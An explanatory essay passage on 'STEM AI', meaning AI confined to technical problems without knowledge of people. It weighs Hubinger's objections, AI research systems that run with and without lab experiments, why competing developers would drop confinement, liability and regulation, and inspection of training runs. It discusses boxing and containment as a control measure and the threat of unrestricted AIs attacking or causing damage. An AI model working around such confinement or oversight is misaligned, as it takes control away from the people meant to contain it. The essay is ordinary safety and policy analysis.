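Hubinger considers performance competitiveness one of the biggest obstacles for STEM AI, since a system confined to STEM problems could be useless for most other work. But he also thinks that solving problems such as protein folding could lead to cures for major illnesses and bring economic gains easily larger than those from any other form of advanced AI. STEM AI might therefore be a perfectly acceptable substitute for someone who mainly wants these benefits. The gains might even put its owner far enough ahead of everyone else to invest heavily in making more general systems safe.

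His main objection is that STEM AI could not help with that work itself. Many researchers hope to use their first advanced AI to help align the second, that is, make sure it pursues the goals people intend. According to Hubinger, STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that can't do this, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them.

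The system's discoveries could also make dangerous AI easier to build. A processor that halved the cost of computing, for example, would let every developer train a larger general model for the same money. An excellent heat exchanger could have a similar effect by making data centres cheaper to cool. Hubinger worries that the world would then have more powerful technology but no better understanding of how to align the AIs built with it.

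He suggests directing STEM AI towards technology that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer). He is unsure whether this is possible or would help. Working on emulation would also weaken the restriction, because the AI would have to study human brains, and a successful emulation would be the most complete model of a human anyone could make.

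Hubinger's claim that STEM AI cannot do alignment work seems slightly too strong. People could state part of an alignment problem as a theorem, and an AI could prove it without knowing why they cared. It might also find the kind of certificates Dalrymple's programme needs. But people would have to decide what to prove, and the commenter who raised the CPU example knew of no proposed solution to alignment that was held up by an unproved mathematical conjecture.

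### Can an AI do research without experiments?

Chip designers can rely on measurements that factories have already made, but in a newer field those measurements may not exist. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI could not design a new kind of self-replicating molecular machine that works straight away. The AI would need experiments, and at least some of them would have to establish how the physical world behaves. It would also need good laboratories that could build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

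The article considers electronics as a counterexample, because engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time it is built. They can do this because earlier experiments have established how each component behaves. A copper heat exchanger has the same advantage, but molecular machines do not, and better computing might not make up for the missing experiments. In a forum discussion of such machines, one commenter noted that atoms on silicon and gold surfaces rearrange themselves in ways that simulations fail to predict when they are light enough on computing to be practical. Developers could train a network to imitate a simulation that needs more computing, but without laboratory data they could not check whether the network or the simulation was right.

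Even an AI that is free to run experiments may prefer to simulate. In a fictional account published by Asimov Press, an AI inventor finds the real world too slow and messy, and decides that the success of its molecular project will depend on the quality of its simulations. Real researchers face the same choice between a simulated test that takes seconds and a laboratory test that takes days.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that does research without running new experiments. Given a research goal and existing data, it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours, then writes a report. Scientists who checked statements from its reports judged about 79% of them accurate. The rate was about 86% for statements based on data analysis, but only 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. A scientist could use such a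 system to find ideas worth testing, but would be unwise to accept its theories untested.

In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents design small antibody fragments against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose four existing fragments to modify and wrote a procedure that scored the changes with three computer models. People then made 92 of the designs, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus. The agents produced these two without laboratory feedback, although they started from fragments that earlier researchers had found by experiment.

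Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, received laboratory results while it worked. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues asked it to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. People tested its first list of drugs, and Robin analysed the results and suggested an experiment to find out how one promising drug worked. Its second list included ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, which performed better in the cell tests. The researchers did not test ripasudil on patients with macular degeneration.

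OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further by connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes their work to reduce the cost of making proteins from the contents of cells, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the data to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, one test protein cost 40% less to make than in the best earlier result. People still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures. The comparison does not show how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices and how much from testing so many mixtures.

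These four systems worked on different problems, so their results do not measure the value of feedback. All of them also used general language models. The Ginkgo experiment does show why developers want feedback, because a computer could not have calculated the protein yield of each mixture accurately enough to replace the measurements.

Whether a person or a robot carries out the experiment matters little for the safety argument. People carried out Robin's experiments, but the real results still influenced what it proposed next, and training such a system on its laboratory successes would reward it for real-world outcomes.

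People can recover some of the benefit of experiments by using the results only to correct the simulation between searches, but this slows the project. If they spent a week checking each correction in a six-round project, the five corrections would add five weeks. That delay would be small for a drug company whose experiments take months, but a laboratory whose robots finish a round every day would take about seven times as long. The AI also couldn't choose the most informative experiment unless people allowed it to optimise for information as well as for the design.

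### Why would a developer accept the restriction?

A developer may be unwilling to accept even a small penalty if its competitors accept none. In the 2022 discussion, a commenter predicted that as AI spread, someone less careful would eventually confine it badly. The commenter also thought developers would deliberately weaken the confinement, since the AI with more complete and up-to-date information would probably win a competition. Noosphere89's remark about selfish developers doesn't answer this, because it relies on the penalty being almost zero.

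*Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) makes a similar argument, but accepts that confinement could work technically, because developers can add many independent safeguards and an AI would know little about them. Microsoft had just connected what appeared to be GPT-4 to the internet through Bing, and free software let anyone do the same with an open model. The author concluded that developers would give powerful AIs internet access immediately, probably even during training. This prediction has largely held, since developers now routinely sell agents that browse the web and operate computers.

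Firms also face commercial pressure to widen the role of AI systems that begin with a narrow job. A firm whose AI designs excellent exchangers, for example, will soon want it to order the copper. Someone asked Barnett and Gillen whether their argument assumed that a science AI would end up handling purchases and other business for its projects. The reply was that it did not, but that economic pressure to expand the use of powerful AI would add to the risk.

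A sensible firm might refuse a restriction that would benefit everyone. Suppose a firm earns 100 from an unrestricted AI, whatever its rivals do. With a restricted AI, it earns 70 if its rivals also accept the restriction, but only 20 if they don't, because its customers leave. The unrestricted AI has a 5% chance of causing damage worth 1,000. If all the firms accepted the restriction, each would lose 30 in earnings but prevent 50 in expected damage.

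If the firm expects to pay only a fifth of any damage, its unrestricted AI is worth 100 − 10 = 90, which is more than a restricted one is worth whether its rivals accept the restriction (70) or refuse it (20). A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would reduce the 90 to 100 − 50 = 50. The firm would then accept the restriction only if it expected its rivals to do so too. Liability alone would not be enough, because each firm would also need some assurance that its rivals would accept the restriction. Liability would work even less well for a catastrophe, since no firm could pay for the damage.

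A rule that gave this assurance would have to cover every developer who could build a comparable system, including those in other countries and those who use their AI only internally. It would have to limit what an AI learns, what tools it has and how its results leave the computer, because a firm could otherwise keep one limit and drop the rest. Anyone with a copy of an openly available model can also ignore the rule. Such models led ARIA to drop part of its programme.

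Existing law gives developers only a small incentive to restrict their systems. The European Union's AI Act places its main duties for model developers on general-purpose models, so those duties do not apply to a network that can only design heat exchangers. But the Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, even if those models can represent human behaviour or control laboratory equipment. Lawmakers could favour restricted systems by making that exemption depend on the limits described above.

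Inspectors would also need a way to check compliance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips used for training should save occasional copies of a network's parameters. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training data and code, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the run and compare the results with the saved copies. Deterministic training would make this easier, because repeating an accurately recorded run should give exactly the same result. Inspectors could then search the data for material about people, but they would find it harder to prove that nobody had later connected the finished network to the internet.

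### Would a few important results be enough?

A restricted AI doesn't have to compete on every task if people need it for only a few. Some participants in the 2022 discussion hoped it could help with a "pivotal act", a single achievement that would greatly reduce the danger from AIs built later. The commenter who had compared Team A with Team B described three opinions about Team B's AI. Some people consider it too useless to discuss, others think it could perform a pivotal act, and others would use it only to test alignment solutions safely. The commenter mostly agreed with the first group and was very sceptical of the second, because proof assistants were "neat" but seemed unlikely to change the world much.

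This scepticism about proofs looks less convincing in 2026, now that general-purpose AI can prove useful facts about widely used software. If a restricted AI could do the same, people could use it to remove security flaws that hostile AIs might otherwise exploit. They would still have to write the specifications. They might not need a restricted AI, though, because a proof checker can reject a false proof from any AI. The restriction would mainly protect them from whatever else an unrestricted AI might do while searching for the proof.

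Medicine is another promising case, because a laboratory needs to find a good protein only once and people can then use it many times. The laboratory can therefore search slowly and check its results carefully. Hubinger makes a related point about microscope AI, a proposal in which people study what a network has learned instead of letting it act. If people want help with only a few important decisions, keeping a person involved in each one takes fairly little extra work. This would also hold for a firm that used a restricted AI to design one exchanger for all forty of its plants, but not for a firm that wanted an AI to adjust every valve each second.

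Noosphere89 was more interested in using confinement to make alignment research safer. Developers could test an AI, correct its faults and try again without the risk that a single failure would be disastrous. One commenter doubted that this would work for any system containing a large language model, because it would be extremely hard to filter all the implicit information out of its training data. An AI that knew nothing about people would be easier to confine, but testing it would reveal little about how a more knowledgeable AI would treat them.

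A cure for a disease would be valuable even if another developer released an unrestricted AI the following year. Protecting people from that AI would be harder. A commenter in the 2022 discussion said that nobody had offered a plausible plan for doing so with an AI that does not know people exist. Verified software might make the unrestricted AI's attacks less effective, and wealth from new inventions might pay for safety research, but neither would stop the other developer from releasing that AI.
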